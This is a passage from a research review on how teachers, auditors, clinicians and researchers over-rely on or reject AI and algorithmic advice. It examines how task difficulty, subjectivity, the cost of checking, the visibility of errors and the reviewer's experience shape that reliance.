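The teachers were wary of letting AI grade students. At the end of the survey, they rated AI's ability to grade fairly at an average of 0.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. Their average ratings were −1.03 for willingness to let it grade and −1.33 for the ethical acceptability of doing so. Yet 48% used AI tools at least weekly to prepare lessons. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that the biggest surprise was how poorly teachers' behaviour matched their stated opinions of AI, and that distrust had not made them more vigilant.

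Teachers' opinions of AI varied widely, and those who deferred to it most may have been the ones who trusted it. These averages therefore don't show that the same teachers both distrusted AI and deferred to it. The label's effect on harsh scores was clear among teachers who were confident with technology, but not among less confident teachers.

A teacher can also object to AI grading on moral grounds without thinking that AI is bad at adding up marks. About three-quarters of the written comments expressing reservations concerned moral or ethical blind spots, such as an AI's inability to consider a student's illness or difficult home life, and a quarter concerned technical limits. One teacher considered AI fair and accurate in science but doubted that it could grade the humanities.

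The comparison is even harder because about half of the teachers answered the survey just after seeing a wrong score that they believed came from an AI. Some of their distrust may have been a reaction to that score. To find out whether distrust protects against wrong advice, researchers would have to ask teachers whether they trust AI before the experiment, then check whether the sceptics corrected more of the AI's errors.

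## Difficulty, subjectivity and ease of checking

A reviewer who distrusts AI in general may still accept its advice on one task and reject it on another, so the task itself may predict errors better than the reviewer's attitude does. Researchers have looked for the features that matter, but words such as "complex" often cover three of them at once:

- **Difficulty** is how often a competent reviewer, working alone, gets the case wrong.
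- **Subjectivity** is how far competent reviewers can disagree without any of them being mistaken.
- **Checking cost** is the time and effort it takes to find out whether a given piece of advice is right.

A task's difficulty, subjectivity and ease of checking can vary separately. An auditor might search 50,000 payments for one invoice that a company paid twice. That is hard to do by eye, but if a tool points to the two payments, she can confirm the match in a minute. A lawyer might use a tool to search a 400-page file for any mention of an earlier complaint. The question is simple and has a definite answer, but if the tool finds nothing, he can only check by reading the file. When a judge decides how much mercy a young offender deserves, there is no fact to check that would settle the question.

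The effort needed to check advice can also vary within one task. When a mammogram has a mark, the radiologist can check that spot, but when it has none, the radiologist has to search the whole image. A reviewer who makes only the easy checks will therefore tend to catch commission errors and miss omission errors.

### Harder cases

People rely more on advice when a case is hard, and slightly more again when they think the advice comes from an algorithm. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) ran three experiments in which about 1,500 online workers estimated the number of people in photographs of crowds. The crowds ranged from 15 to 5,000 people, and each easy picture was one quarter of a hard one. Participants made a first guess, saw advice and could then revise their guess. The advice was labelled as coming from either "an algorithm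 trained on 5000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always the true number.

In the first experiment, the weight of advice rose by about 0.13 from easy to hard pictures when the advice was labelled as coming from a crowd, and by about 0.17 when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. Nearly four-fifths of the increase for the algorithm would therefore have happened with advice from people too. The extra increase of about 0.04 is small, but it appeared in all three experiments. In the second, where each participant saw both labels, people gave the two sources similar weight on easy pictures and clearly more weight to the algorithm on hard ones.

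In their third experiment, Bogert and colleagues made half of the advice wrong by doubling the true number. People gave wrong advice less weight than correct advice, by about 0.11 when it came from the crowd and 0.15 when it came from the algorithm. But their model estimates that this gap shrinks by about 0.15 on hard pictures, which implies that people discounted wrong advice on easy pictures and hardly did so on hard ones. Anyone can see that a picture of 20 people doesn't contain 40, but few could tell whether a packed stadium stand holds 2,000 or 4,000. This evidence suggests that difficulty makes people more willing to accept advice and less able to tell whether it is right.

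Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how difficulty affects reliance on algorithms. Bogert and colleagues cite Logg and colleagues, who found that difficulty did not affect people's preference for algorithmic advice, and another study in which people relied on algorithms less as tasks became harder. Bogert and colleagues attribute their own result to manipulating difficulty more strongly and precisely. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) finds a similar lack of agreement about whether automated aids improve performance on difficult tasks.

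Relying more on a tool in hard cases can be good judgement. In the experiments reported in *Adapting to the algorithm*, participants learned how accurate an algorithm was and received feedback on their own accuracy. Most then requested the algorithm's advice mainly on the harder items, and ignored or overruled it on the easier ones. Whether this helps depends on how good the tool is at hard cases. Suppose an inspector is right on 60% of hard cases. If the tool is right on 80% of them, she should follow it there. If it is right on only 55%, because blurred photographs and missing records make those cases hard for both of them, relying on it more will lower her accuracy. Reviewers usually see only a tool's average accuracy, and they can't tell from that whether it is better than they are on hard cases.

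The evidence from medicine is mixed. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, by Heudel and colleagues, reports that automation bias is particularly strong in ambiguous cases, in rare conditions and under time pressure. It also describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through challenging eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work less demanding, even in cases where they changed a right answer to a wrong one. In about a third of cases, their confidence rose without justification. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions tended to make radiologists less accurate when those predictions were uncertain.

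Goddard and colleagues listed task complexity among the influences on automation bias, but an experiment designed to test this found no effect. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, medical students made similar numbers of automation-bias errors in simpler and more complex prescribing scenarios, and interruptions made no difference either. The software's advice isn't necessarily harder to check in a complex scenario. If a reference book shows whether two drugs interact, a prescriber can look that up however many other drugs the patient is taking.

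### Matters of judgement

People choosing whom to consult tend to avoid algorithms for tasks that seem subjective. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Lehmann and Bos, 2019) found that consumers trusted and relied on algorithms less for such tasks than for those that seemed objective. *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), a shorter article by the same researchers, describes some of the experiments. In one, they advertised financial advice and dating advice from either a human or an algorithm. For finance, 1.8% of people clicked on the human adviser's advertisement and 1.6% on the algorithm's. For dating, the figures were 2.1% and 0.5%.

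Dating and finance differ in many ways, so the researchers also varied how subjective a single task seemed. Participants forecast the value of a stock index with an algorithm's help. Some read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. The average reliance score was 0.41 with the objective description and 0.22 with the subjective one. But when participants had also read that algorithms can create art and music and recognise emotions, the scores were 0.40 and 0.36 respectively. People seem to discount an algorithm on a subjective task because they believe it lacks the abilities the task needs, and that belief can change.

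That belief was easier to hold in 2019, before language models could write fluent essays and discuss people's feelings. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people online to evaluate answers to objective and subjective questions about economics. The information they received about whether a human or an algorithm had written the answers varied. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers.

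Even in 2019, the pattern depended on what researchers asked people to do. Logg and colleagues found that members of the public gave more weight to advice labelled as algorithmic when forecasting the popularity of songs and whether one person would find another attractive, topics at least as subjective as share prices. But these participants had already been given the advice and were using it to make numerical forecasts that would turn out right or wrong, whereas someone who clicks on an advertisement for dating advice is choosing an adviser for his own life. A professional reviewer's position is usually closer to the forecasters', because her employer has chosen the tool and the advice arrives with the case.

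The best test of how subjectivity affects professionals' reliance on algorithms comes from auditing. A company's accounts contain estimates, such as how much a bank expects to lose on its loans, and managers have an interest in making them look favourable. Auditors often ask specialists in their own firm for an independent estimate. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) tested how auditors respond when an estimate that contradicts management's comes from the firm's AI system instead of a specialist. Auditors who received it from the AI proposed smaller adjustments to management's estimates, particularly when management had used relatively objective inputs.

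An earlier working paper on the experiment, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the participants were 170 auditors from the four largest accounting firms, with about four years' experience on average. They reviewed a fictitious bank whose managers had valued the property securing its loans. The audit firm's evidence, based on three indices of property prices, suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. The managers had used only the two indices that gave the highest values.

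All the auditors saw the same contrary evidence, but some read that the firm's valuation specialists had produced it and others that an AI system had. The researchers also varied how the managers had reached their figure. In one version, the bank's loan officers and credit analysts had updated the property values using their own judgement and various methods. In the other, the managers had applied detailed market data to every loan in the same way. The auditors then proposed an adjustment.

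| Source of the firm's evidence | Managers relied on staff judgement | Managers relied on market data |
|---|---|---|
| **Human specialists** | 22.1 | 19.8 |
| **AI system** | 19.9 | 11.2 |

*Average proposed adjustment, in millions of dollars. Full acceptance of the firm's evidence would mean an adjustment of 28.*

If we treat $28 million as the advice and no adjustment as the starting point, auditors moved 71% to 79% of the way in three of the four groups, but only 40% when the AI's evidence contradicted an estimate based on market data. This is algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because the evidence was identical and the firm endorsed both sources in the same terms. Auditors in both groups agreed that their firm regarded the source as credible.

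In this experiment, the "objective inputs" were in the managers' evidence, which either an AI or a human specialist contradicted. Auditors thought better of that evidence when it rested on market data, whichever source contradicted it, but this led to clearly smaller adjustments only when the source was the AI. The appearance of objectivity was also a poor reason to make smaller adjustments, because managers who choose which indices to use can shift the value of every loan at once.

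The result therefore doesn't directly contradict the finding that people trust algorithms more on objective tasks. In both cases, people favour whatever looks objective, which here was the managers' estimate. The other version of the case is harder to reconcile with the consumer studies. When the bank's figure rested on staff judgement, the whole dispute looked more subjective, so we would expect the most aversion from those studies. Yet the auditors treated the AI's evidence almost the same as the specialists', and the small difference could easily be due to chance.

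The evidence that auditors discounted the AI when it opposed market data is stronger than the evidence that objectivity caused the discount. The researchers dropped 29 auditors who misremembered either the source of the evidence or the managers' method. In the remaining 170, the effect of the AI label depended on the managers' method, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.02. With all 199 included, the p-value was 0.16. Excluding inattentive participants reduces noise, but it can also make the groups less comparable when exclusion depends on what people remember after reading different versions. Only 4% of the participants had worked with AI on an audit, and many may therefore have been reacting to something unfamiliar.

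How a firm presents its tool may also matter. Gies College of Business (2025) describes a later study by Commerford and Ulla, two of the same researchers, in which a firm's description of how its AI adapts influenced how much people relied on the AI's estimates.

Among the Greek teachers, the AI label had a clear effect on harsh scores only in the humanities. Together with the finding on auditors, this suggests that subjectivity may affect professionals reviewing advice differently from consumers choosing an adviser. A consumer who thinks a machine can't understand romance can choose another adviser, but a reviewer who has to respond to a score of 5 out of 10 needs a reason to change it, which may be harder to find in a subjective field. However, both findings on professionals rest on differences between subgroups, and neither experiment varied the subjectivity of the reviewer's own task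 while keeping everything else the same.

### The cost of checking

Lyell and Coiera found that people can over-rely on automated tools, a tendency called automation bias, even when they have only one task. Earlier research had held that this happened only when people had several tasks at once. The review covered studies in which participants could have checked the tool and could have done the task by hand. Of 890 papers, 40 qualified, six of them in health care. The reviewers rated each task's "verification complexity", or how demanding it was to establish whether the tool was right. Among people with a single task, automation bias typically occurred when they were making a diagnosis and verification was complex, and less typically when they were monitoring a system.

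A pilot can check a warning that an engine is overheating by comparing one light with one gauge. A doctor may have to repeat the whole diagnosis to check a suggested one, so the tool saves her time only if she skips the check. But the studies in the review differed in many ways besides ease of checking. Tasks that are complicated to check are often difficult too, and a comparison between studies can't fully separate the two.

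Some simple arithmetic shows why they need separating. A check is worth making if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss from an undetected error, and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10% of routine cases, a check catches 80% of its errors, and an undetected error costs 200 minutes of later work. A check is then worth up to 0.1 × 0.8 × 200 = 16 minutes. In difficult cases, the tool might be wrong 20% of the time, but if a check catches only 30% of the errors, it is worth just 12 minutes. A sensible reviewer could therefore spend less time checking the cases where the tool is wrong twice as often. When an undetected error means a missed cancer, *L* is much larger and the check is worth making in both kinds of case, but the patient bears most of that loss while the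 reviewer bears the cost of the check.

The data-labelling experiment is still the clearest evidence that the effort involved matters, since people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took more work. But professionals don't always accept advice that is hard to check. The bone-age radiologists, who couldn't verify the tool's answer, usually kept their own. Reviewers who can't check the advice seem to fall back on a default, which may be their own opinion if they have already formed one, or the tool's answer if they haven't. Difficulty in checking makes it harder to tell right advice from wrong, but doesn't by itself determine whether people rely on the advice too much or too little.

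### Checking published research with ChatGPT

A large experiment with a generative AI tool included both a task that was easy to check and one that wasn't. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, examined published social-science papers, work similar to an audit. They worked in 103 teams at events held during 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a paper using the original data and code, look for errors in the code, and propose further tests of the paper's conclusions.

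The experimenters randomly assigned the teams to three ways of working. Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT (GPT-4 and GPT-4o) as much as they liked. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the paper, the data or the original code themselves.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Teams that reproduced the results** | 94% | 91% | 37% |
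| **Average time to reproduce them** | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| **Major errors found per team** | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| **Minor errors found per team** | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Reproducing a result is easy to check, because a team can compare its number with the one in the paper. If ChatGPT suggests faulty code, the team soon finds out. AI-assisted teams reproduced results about as well as human-only teams. A search for errors is harder to check, because a team that has overlooked an error sees the same thing as a team whose paper has none. AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could affect a paper's claims) as human-only teams. After adjusting for differences between teams and events, Brodeur and colleagues estimated the gap at about one error per team (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7).

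This fits the idea that people over-rely on a tool when its omissions are hard to detect, but the experiment can't confirm it because nobody recorded which suggestions the teams accepted or whether they were right. The AI-assisted teams may have spent time on prompts instead of reading code. Teams that used ChatGPT less also tended to find fewer errors, which is the opposite of what one would expect if heavy use made people careless, although that difference could be due to chance.

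The gap in major errors is also less certain than it looks. The number found varied widely between human-only teams, so a few excellent teams may account for much of the average. Of the errors the researchers had identified before the events, the human-only and AI-assisted teams missed similar shares. All three groups missed most of these errors, about 85% on average.

The AI-led teams did poorly both because people lost the ability to check and because the models were weak. These teams mostly failed by finding too little, with no clear evidence that they reported more false errors than the others. Brodeur and colleagues describe the 37% as a lower bound on what AI could do alone, and developers have since replaced both models with much stronger ones. The comparison between human-only and AI-assisted teams may remain relevant longer, since a reviewer still gets no signal when a better model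 overlooks something.

In focus groups held months later, AI-assisted participants said ChatGPT had sped up their work, but the recorded times show no such benefit. Participants received authorship of the paper regardless of how well they did, so they had less reason to be thorough than an auditor who signs an opinion.

### The wider pattern

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, suggest that the type of task matters well beyond these examples. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses appeared in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed more promise. People and AI together tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when it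 was better. This pattern would follow if people are poor at recognising when a better tool is right, but we can't tell from a loss in overall accuracy whether they accepted too much advice or too little.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, pooled 163 studies of whether people favour AI or humans. They found that people favour AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment, and favour humans otherwise. This may explain part of the effect of subjectivity, since dating advice seems to call for both human abilities and attention to the individual. The finding applies less obviously to a reviewer, who is judging someone else's case. Neither average estimates how professional reviewers behave, so the studies of auditors, clinicians and teachers remain the better guide, though they are few and small.

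| Feature | Predicted effect | Evidence from lay people | Evidence from professionals and trainees |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harder case** | More acceptance of advice, whether right or wrong | Bogert and colleagues found more reliance on all advice and slightly more on algorithms. Logg and colleagues found no extra reliance on algorithms. | **Conflict.** Clinicians with a conversational AI gained unjustified confidence on hard eye cases. Complexity made no difference to medical students' prescribing errors. |
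| **More subjective task** | Aversion when people choose an adviser, but possibly deference when they review advice | Castelo and colleagues found aversion. Logg and colleagues found the reverse for songs and attraction, and Antoniou found no aversion. | **Conflict with the preference studies.** Auditors discounted AI less when the client's estimate rested on judgement. The AI label increased humanities teachers' errors on harsh scores. |
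| **Costlier check** | Worse discrimination, and usually more over-reliance | People labelling data corrected fewer wrong suggestions when it took more effort. | **Conflict.** AI-assisted researchers found fewer major errors. Bone-age radiologists kept their own answers when they couldn't check the tool's. |

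## What happens after reviewers see the tool err

Reviewers who can't check a tool's advice on a particular case may still judge the tool by its record, which will usually include mistakes. In one set of experiments, people who watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to use it, even though it was more accurate than they were.

### The experiments behind "algorithm aversion"

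In the first of five experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 361 people to act as business school admissions officers. Participants read facts about real students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each student's success as a percentile among classmates. They also learned that analysts had built a statistical model to make the same predictions from the same facts.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group predicted the success of 15 students and saw the right answer after each prediction. Another saw the model's predictions for 15 students and the right answers. A third made predictions and saw the model's too, and the fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. The choice applied to all ten, and each prediction within 5 percentiles of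 the truth earned a dollar.

People who had seen the model perform were much less likely to choose it. The published significance tests imply a gap of about 40 percentage points between people who had seen both the model's predictions and their own and people who had never seen the model's. Seeing their own errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose their own predictions. Choosing their own predictions over the model's cost them money, since the model's would have earned an average of $1.78 and their own $1.38.

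In two of the other experiments, people instead ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. The model missed by about 4 ranks on average and the participants by about 8. People who had seen the model perform were still less willing to use it, but the gap was only about 15 points in the larger experiment, which had 1,036 participants. Dietvorst and colleagues ran this larger experiment to check the result because some similar earlier studies had produced weaker ones.

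Attachment to one's own judgement can't fully explain these choices. In another experiment, 354 people chose between the model and a stranger from the first experiment. They too were less likely to choose the model after seeing it perform. Across all five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better.

These results apply to people who have seen an algorithm perform. People who had not seen the model's predictions were more confident in it than in the human forecaster, so they did not start out averse to algorithms. This fits Logg and colleagues' finding that members of the public give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm.

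None of the five samples consisted of professionals. The laboratory participants were 21 to 24 years old on average, and the rest were online workers in their early thirties. Participants chose the model more often when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts than when it was their own, so Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whose forecasts the algorithm could replace. That group would include many professionals, but the evidence comes from comparing separate experiments.

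### How much confidence the model deserved

The admissions model was not very good. Its predictions were off by about 23 percentile points on average, and predicting the 50th percentile for every student would have been off by about 25. Participants who watched the model were right to be unimpressed, but their own predictions were worse, off by about 27 points. The airline model improved much more on always guessing the middle rank, which would have produced an average error of about 12.5. This may be why seeing it perform put fewer people off, although the two tasks also differed in other ways.

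People also began with unrealistic expectations. In the larger airline experiment, they estimated how many of the 50 states the model would rank perfectly and how many they themselves would.

| What people had seen | Expected from the model | Expected from themselves |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither set of forecasts** | 30.4 | 16.7 |
| **Their own only** | 25.2 | 8.4 |
| **The model's only** | 15.2 | 9.1 |
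| **Both** | 15.8 | 8.6 |
| **Actual performance** | 6.0 | 2.2 |

After people saw the model perform, their expectations of it fell by half but were still more than twice as high as they should have been. Much of the lost confidence was therefore a reasonable correction. People also halved their expectations of themselves after seeing their own forecasts, so by this measure they were no harsher towards the model than towards themselves.

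In the first experiment, seeing the model perform reduced people's general confidence in it from about 3.0 to 2.5 on a five-point scale. Seeing their own results reduced their confidence in themselves only from 2.7 to 2.5, a drop that could be due to chance. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

Dietvorst's later research may explain this preference. According to Chicago Booth, he found that people use human judgement by default and ask whether an algorithm meets a performance target, when they should ask whether it beats the human. Someone who wants forecasts within 5 percentiles will reject a model that misses by 23, even if a human's forecasts miss by 27.

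### Algorithms in unpredictable fields

Dietvorst and Bharti proposed a different explanation in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (2020), which reports nine studies with 4,820 participants. They found that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. As a result, people may prefer a forecaster who is sometimes nearly perfect and sometimes far off over one who is always moderately wrong.

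People may prefer an expert who is sometimes exactly right to a model that is more accurate on average. Suppose the model's forecasts are always off by 9 points, while the expert's are exactly right half the time and off by 25 otherwise, for an average error of 12.5. If people's displeasure grows with the square root of the error (used here only to illustrate diminishing sensitivity), it is 3 for the model and averages 2.5 for the expert, so they will prefer the expert. In fields with a lot of chance, even the best possible model makes sizeable errors, and people may take a risk on human judgement instead. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes this as a willingness to take risks in pursuit of exceptional accuracy, which need not involve any dislike of algorithms.

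This account only partly fits the earlier results. In the larger airline experiment, people in every group thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, so they should have chosen it if they only wanted the best chance of a perfect answer. But even among those who expected more perfect predictions from the model, seeing it perform reduced the share who chose it from 63% to 55%.

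The theory also applies less directly to some professional work. A slightly wrong sales forecast may be nearly as useful as a perfect one, but a radiologist's decision to recall a patient is either right or wrong. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) examines whether people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts.

### What makes an error visible

The participants in the 2015 experiments learned the right answer after every forecast, which professionals often don't. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to use algorithms more readily when they don't see the errors. A reviewer can notice an error because the advice immediately looks wrong or because the outcome later contradicts it.

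An error that looks absurd to a specialist can damage a tool's reputation more than a subtle error with larger consequences. Suppose a tool that checks tax returns classifies a dairy farm's cattle feed as entertainment. Any inspector will spot that. If the tool instead accepts a building project as a repair when the law treats it as an improvement, the inspector may well agree with it, even though this error could cost far more.

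An absurd error can be a good reason to trust a tool less, because it suggests that the tool lacks some basic information. The inspector might sensibly check the tool's other advice on farms, but she would be wrong to ignore its advice on restaurants unless the same weakness affects that advice too. Participants in the 2015 experiments rated models as better than people at avoiding obvious mistakes, so an obvious mistake may surprise people more when a tool makes it than when a colleague does.

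The timing of errors could matter too. Suppose 100 inspectors start using a tool that is wrong in 10% of cases, with errors falling at random. About 35 of them will see no errors in their first ten cases, while about 7 will see three or more. These differences will mostly even out if they all keep using the tool and checking its advice, but an inspector who gives up on it after ten cases will never see its later successes. A late error reduces an inspector's trust less if she weighs it against a long good record, and she may not notice it at all if she has stopped checking a tool that is usually right. This effect of timing is an inference, since the 2015 experiments did not compare early errors with late ones.

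Fields also differ in whether anyone learns the outcome. A weather forecaster knows by the next day whether it rained. A bank learns whether a borrower repaid a loan, but not whether a rejected applicant would have. For other decisions, such as how severe a criminal sentence should be, no later event shows who was right.

### Learning only from the cases where one acts

Reviewers may misjudge a tool even if they have no prejudice against it and respond sensibly to every outcome they see. De Véricourt and Gurkan showed how in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023), a mathematical model of a person who supervises a machine. For a doctor deciding whether to order biopsies, it works as follows:

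1. The machine is either better or worse than the doctor. She doesn't know which, but has some belief about how likely it is to be better.
2. For each patient, she forms her own opinion and sees the machine's.
3. She combines the two, giving the machine's opinion more weight the more she believes in it, and orders a biopsy if the chance of cancer seems high enough.
4. If she orders the biopsy, she learns whether the machine was right and updates her belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. If she doesn't, she learns nothing and her belief stays the same.

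De Véricourt and Gurkan call the last step verification bias. To illustrate its effect, suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and a doctor orders a biopsy if she thinks the chance of cancer is at least 10%. Working alone, she correctly judges 80% of the patients with cancer and 80% of the healthy ones. A better machine would correctly judge 90% of each group, and a worse one 70%. With these numbers, she does best to follow the machine whenever she thinks it is more likely to be the better one than the worse one.

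Suppose the machine is better and the doctor trusts it at first. Over 1,000 patients, it would flag 90 with cancer and 90 who are healthy. Each confirmed cancer multiplies the odds that the machine is better by 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3. Each false alarm multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or a third, which cancels out more than four confirmed cancers. About half of her biopsies reveal false alarms, so she soon loses faith in the machine. It would also correctly clear 810 healthy patients, but she never counts these in its favour because she doesn't biopsy them.

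The doctor now follows her own judgement, which would lead her to biopsy 260 of every 1,000 patients. The machine is right about 234 of those 260, including many healthy people she had wrongly suspected. Her confidence in it recovers and she starts to follow it again, until its false alarms make her distrust it once more. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends when cases that need action are rare enough, which in this example means fewer than about a third of patients.

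The opposite mistake is possible when most cases need action. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients need treatment, the machine is worse than the doctor at identifying them, and she treats only when the need seems at least 80% likely. If she begins by trusting the machine, she will treat the 620 patients it flags and find that it was right about 560 of them. She won't find out about the 240 patients it missed, so she may become increasingly certain that it is better than she is. A doctor who starts out sceptical, or sees several early false alarms, may instead learn that it is worse.

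The same process can therefore lead people to rely too little on a good machine or too much on a bad one. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* explains that a person who regularly overrules a machine may not be averse to algorithms. De Véricourt and Gurkan added some distrust of the machine to their model. Within limits, this changed how confident the doctor had to be before she followed the machine, but the same failures occurred.

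The model is not evidence that real doctors behave this way. It assumes that a doctor never learns about a patient she doesn't biopsy, but some missed cancers cause symptoms later. It also assumes that she draws no conclusion from the patients the machine clears, although she could infer that most are probably healthy. But it is common for professionals to see the results of only some of their decisions. Bail judges, for example, see how defendants behave only if they release them.

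### Doctors who kept following a wrong classification

Reviewers can also miss a tool's errors even when they see every outcome. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) presented people who said they worked as doctors with 60 patients who had an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, participants decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

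The classification was worthless because the drug had the same effect on both groups. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, the drug did nothing, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct rating |
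|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: share given the drug** | 89% | 56% | |
| **Experiment 1: effectiveness rating** | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| **Experiment 2: share given the drug** | 78% | 37% | |
| **Experiment 2: effectiveness rating** | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, the doctors gave the drug more often to the patients labelled highly sensitive and thought it worked better for them. In the second, they also believed that a useless drug worked. Only the doctors in the first experiment were asked about their general attitudes to AI and how reliable they thought this system was, and neither significantly affected how often they gave the drug.

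The doctors' own choices helped hide the error. In the first experiment, the average doctor treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. Counting both treated and untreated patients, about 19 of the first group and 14 of the second would recover. The label seemed to predict recovery, but only because the doctors had treated more of the patients who had it. No single patient could reveal the mistake, so doctors had to compare recovery rates among treated patients, which were about 70% in both groups.

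This comparison was also noisy: with 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, recovery rates could easily differ by 14 points by chance. A doctor who began with good reason to believe the label might sensibly have kept some of that belief. Vinas and colleagues did not ask for ratings before treatment began, so the 18.5-point gap in the first experiment may be what remained of a larger one. The belief that the useless drug worked is harder to defend, although the average doctor in the second experiment left only about 6 or 7 "highly sensitive" patients untreated for comparison.

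Laypeople had made the same mistakes in two earlier experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025). Medical training did not prevent the doctors' errors, but the researchers did not compare the two groups directly, and only the doctors were told that the classification came from AI. Because the disease was invented, the doctors also had no medical knowledge with which to question the label. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to it may have been reasonable at first, since doctors normally work with classifications that others have tested. They did not compare the AI label with the same label from a human expert, so the results may not be specific to AI.

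### Whether visible errors lead to under-reliance and hidden ones to over-reliance

These findings suggest that how much a reviewer relies on a tool will depend on how visible its errors are compared with her own. Suppose the tool is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and she is wrong in 20 when working alone but notices only 5 of those errors. If the tool's errors are obvious and she notices 8 of them, she will think she is more accurate than the tool and rely on it too little. If they are subtle and she notices only 1, she will think the tool is almost perfect and accept most of the other 9. The tool is equally accurate either way, and she could make either mistake without being biased for or against algorithms.

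The 2015 experiments fit the first half of the prediction, and the experiments with doctors fit the second. But comparing them can't show that visibility caused the difference, because neither set varied how visible the errors were and the two sets differed in many other ways. For example, the 2015 participants were laypeople who could fall back on their own forecasts, while the doctors knew nothing about the disease.

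Bogert and colleagues came closer to a direct test in a study that used pictures of crowds. Participants discounted wrong advice when the error was obvious but hardly did so when it was not. This doesn't show that seeing an error makes people reject correct advice later, as the prediction requires.

Evidence from professionals at work is mixed. The breast radiologists in the study by Lebovitz and colleagues had grown used to false marks and usually dismissed their tool's advice. This fits the prediction, although they were also short of time. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County could see from a family's records that some risk scores were wrong, yet they corrected many of the low ones without abandoning the tool. Some reviewers who see errors may learn when to doubt a tool instead of coming to doubt all its advice.

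A proper test would randomly assign professionals to tools that had the same overall accuracy but made either obvious or subtle errors. All the tools would then give the same advice on a new set of cases, some of it wrong. If the prediction is right, professionals who had seen obvious errors would reject more of the correct advice, and those who had seen subtle errors would accept more of the wrong advice.

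## Whether experience protects against wrong advice

A reviewer who has judged thousands of cases should find it easier to see when a tool's advice is wrong, but she may also trust her own judgement so much that she rejects advice that is right. Researchers disagree about which effect is stronger, partly because they use the word "experience" for several things.

### Four meanings of experience

Most studies measure experience by years in the field, which are easy to record. Some measure skill by testing how well people judge cases without help. Others ask how familiar people are with AI or how confident they are in their own expertise. A radiologist could have 25 years in the field, average skill, no familiarity with AI and great confidence in her expertise. A study that recorded only her years would miss most of what might affect how she responds to a tool's advice.

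More experienced professionals aren't always more skilled. The bail judges who made better decisions than the algorithm when they overruled it had about as many years of experience as the judges who did worse.

Familiarity with AI does not guarantee protection against wrong advice. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, yet they still reasoned worse after wrong advice than after right advice. In their nine-country survey, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to algorithms. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little more and levelled off among those who knew the most, so a little familiarity may leave people more prone to over-reliance than none.

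People who believe in their own expertise tend to rely less on a tool, whether or not that belief is justified. Lee and Moray (1992), cited by Rosbach and colleagues, found that people are more likely to follow automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. A reviewer who becomes more confident without getting better at judging advice will therefore reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice.

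It is hard to show that experience protects reviewers from wrong advice. Experience protects them only if they reject more of the wrong advice without also rejecting more of the right advice. As with the West Point cadets, showing that experienced reviewers follow wrong advice less often isn't enough. Researchers also need to know how each reviewer answers without advice.

### Studies in which experienced reviewers were misled less

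The most striking difference between experienced and inexperienced reviewers comes from the mammography experiment with 27 radiologists, which Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

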